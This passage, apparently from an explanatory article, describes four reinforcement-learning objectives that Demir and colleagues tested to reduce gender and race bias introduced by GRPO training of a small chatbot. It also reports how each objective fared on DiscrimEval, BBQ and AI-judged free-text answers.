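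However, these conditions compare averages between groups, not the two texts of a swapped pair. Even the version that Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness requires only that the reward model match human preferences to about the same degree for men and women of the same age, for example. If human raters preferred reassurance for women and lists for men, a reward model that copied both preferences could satisfy the condition and still train the chatbot to treat men and women differently.

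### Four training objectives

Demir and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and alter how training uses its scores. In their notation, x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are responses to them, r(x, y) is the reward, and τ(y) is y after a simple program swaps its gendered words. They tested four objectives, each added to or built into ordinary GRPO.

**Response Matching** compares the chatbot's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, without using the reward model for this comparison. At each token of a response, it penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

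**Reward Symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts and uses the average:

½ · [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

In the example, both answers now have an average reward of 7, so the chatbot no longer gains by treating the woman and the man differently. But a response can still score higher despite a large gap between its two rewards. One with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats one with two rewards of 5.

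**Reward Expectation Matching** penalises the difference between the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

½ · (μ − μ′)²

This fails when the reward model uses a different scale for each prompt. If the chatbot gives the list to both people, the rewards are 5 and 9 and the penalty is 8. If it reassures the woman and gives the man the list, the rewards are 6 and 9 and the penalty is only 4.5, so the objective favours unequal treatment.

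**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** solves this by comparing the two sets of responses under the same prompt:

1. Generate 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Swap the gendered words in every response.
3. Under the woman's prompt, compare the average reward of the responses written for her with that of the man's responses, rewritten to refer to a woman.
4. Make the corresponding comparison under the man's prompt.
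5. Square both differences, add them and take half of the total as the penalty.

If the chatbot reassures the woman and gives the man the list, the difference is 6 − 5 = 1 under her prompt and 9 − 8 = 1 under his, so the penalty is 1. If both get the list, the differences are 5 − 5 and 9 − 9, so the penalty is zero. Each difference compares scores under the same prompt, so the higher scores for the man's prompt no longer affect the penalty.

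During training, this penalty becomes a small correction to each response's reward. With both differences equal to 1 and Demir and colleagues' weight of 0.1, a response to the woman loses 0.1 if it scores 0.5 above average under her prompt and 0.5 below average under the man's. It loses nothing if it scores 0.5 above average under both, so the correction doesn't lower the reward just because a response scores well.

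Even when the penalty is zero, the model may give different advice after a swap, because two different sets of answers can have the same average reward. The comparison also depends on the swapping program, which doesn't change names or less explicit clues to gender.

### What the training achieved

Demir and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. The model then treated the groups similarly but was not very helpful. Next, they trained it for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning on pairs they had labelled invariant, which included race and gender swaps.

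Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. Of the five training methods, it produced the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. The AI judges also gave the model's free-text answers the lowest scores on every criterion, including tone and unrequested comments about gender. For example, when asked how a typical female chef trains, the model added that women excel at plant-based cuisine.

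All four new objectives achieved a similar gain in reward on prompts that did not mention people, and they slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. With Reward Expectation Matching, the DiscrimEval gap ended far above its starting level. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest scores from the judges, and most of its remaining failures were unrequested comments or disclaimers.

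Models trained with Reward Symmetrization produced fewer stereotypes but often added paragraphs about gender. In one case, a man and a woman asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. Both got a comparison, but the woman was also told that a fixed rate was safer for women because of their career breaks and lower average incomes. Demir and colleagues suspect that such comments score well under both prompts. If so, averaging the two scores would not discourage them.

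#### Good multiple-choice results, poor free text

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse than Transformed Reward Expectation Matching on free text. A forced-choice answer depends on a single token, and Response Matching directly trains the model to give similar probabilities for that token after both prompts. In a long answer, a small remaining difference can lead the model to write a phrase about gender early on, and the rest of the answer builds on it. Training doesn't correct for this because it compares the model's predictions for the two prompts after the same preceding words, whereas in use the model continues each answer from the words it has already written.

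A model trained this way gave the answer described earlier, which added a gender perspective to a female change management executive's job. The average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts was only 0.007.

BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, was misleading in another way. On its ambiguous questions, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model, although its free-text answers were worse on all four of the judges' criteria. A developer who relied on BBQ would have seen no need for a correction.

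The free-text results depend on three AI judges, whose scores agreed only modestly beyond chance. Each judge received one response at a time and had to predict how its assessment would change if the person belonged to the other group. Taking the median score and averaging over many responses reduces random errors, but not a bias that all three judges share. The dataset also has more race pairs than gender pairs, so the combined scores don't show how well each objective works for gender alone. The experiments used one small model that does not reason before answering, and one reward model, so larger chatbots may respond differently.

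#### Keeping the differences that matter

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no people. They applied Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

This partly avoided the problem that Garg and colleagues had when they limited their penalty to harmless comments. The judges' scores for answers to dependent prompts stayed close to their starting level with both objectives, but fell with ordinary GRPO. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching was right less often than the other two. The mixture also weakened the benefit on yes-or-no decisions, and all three methods ended with about the same gap on DiscrimEval.
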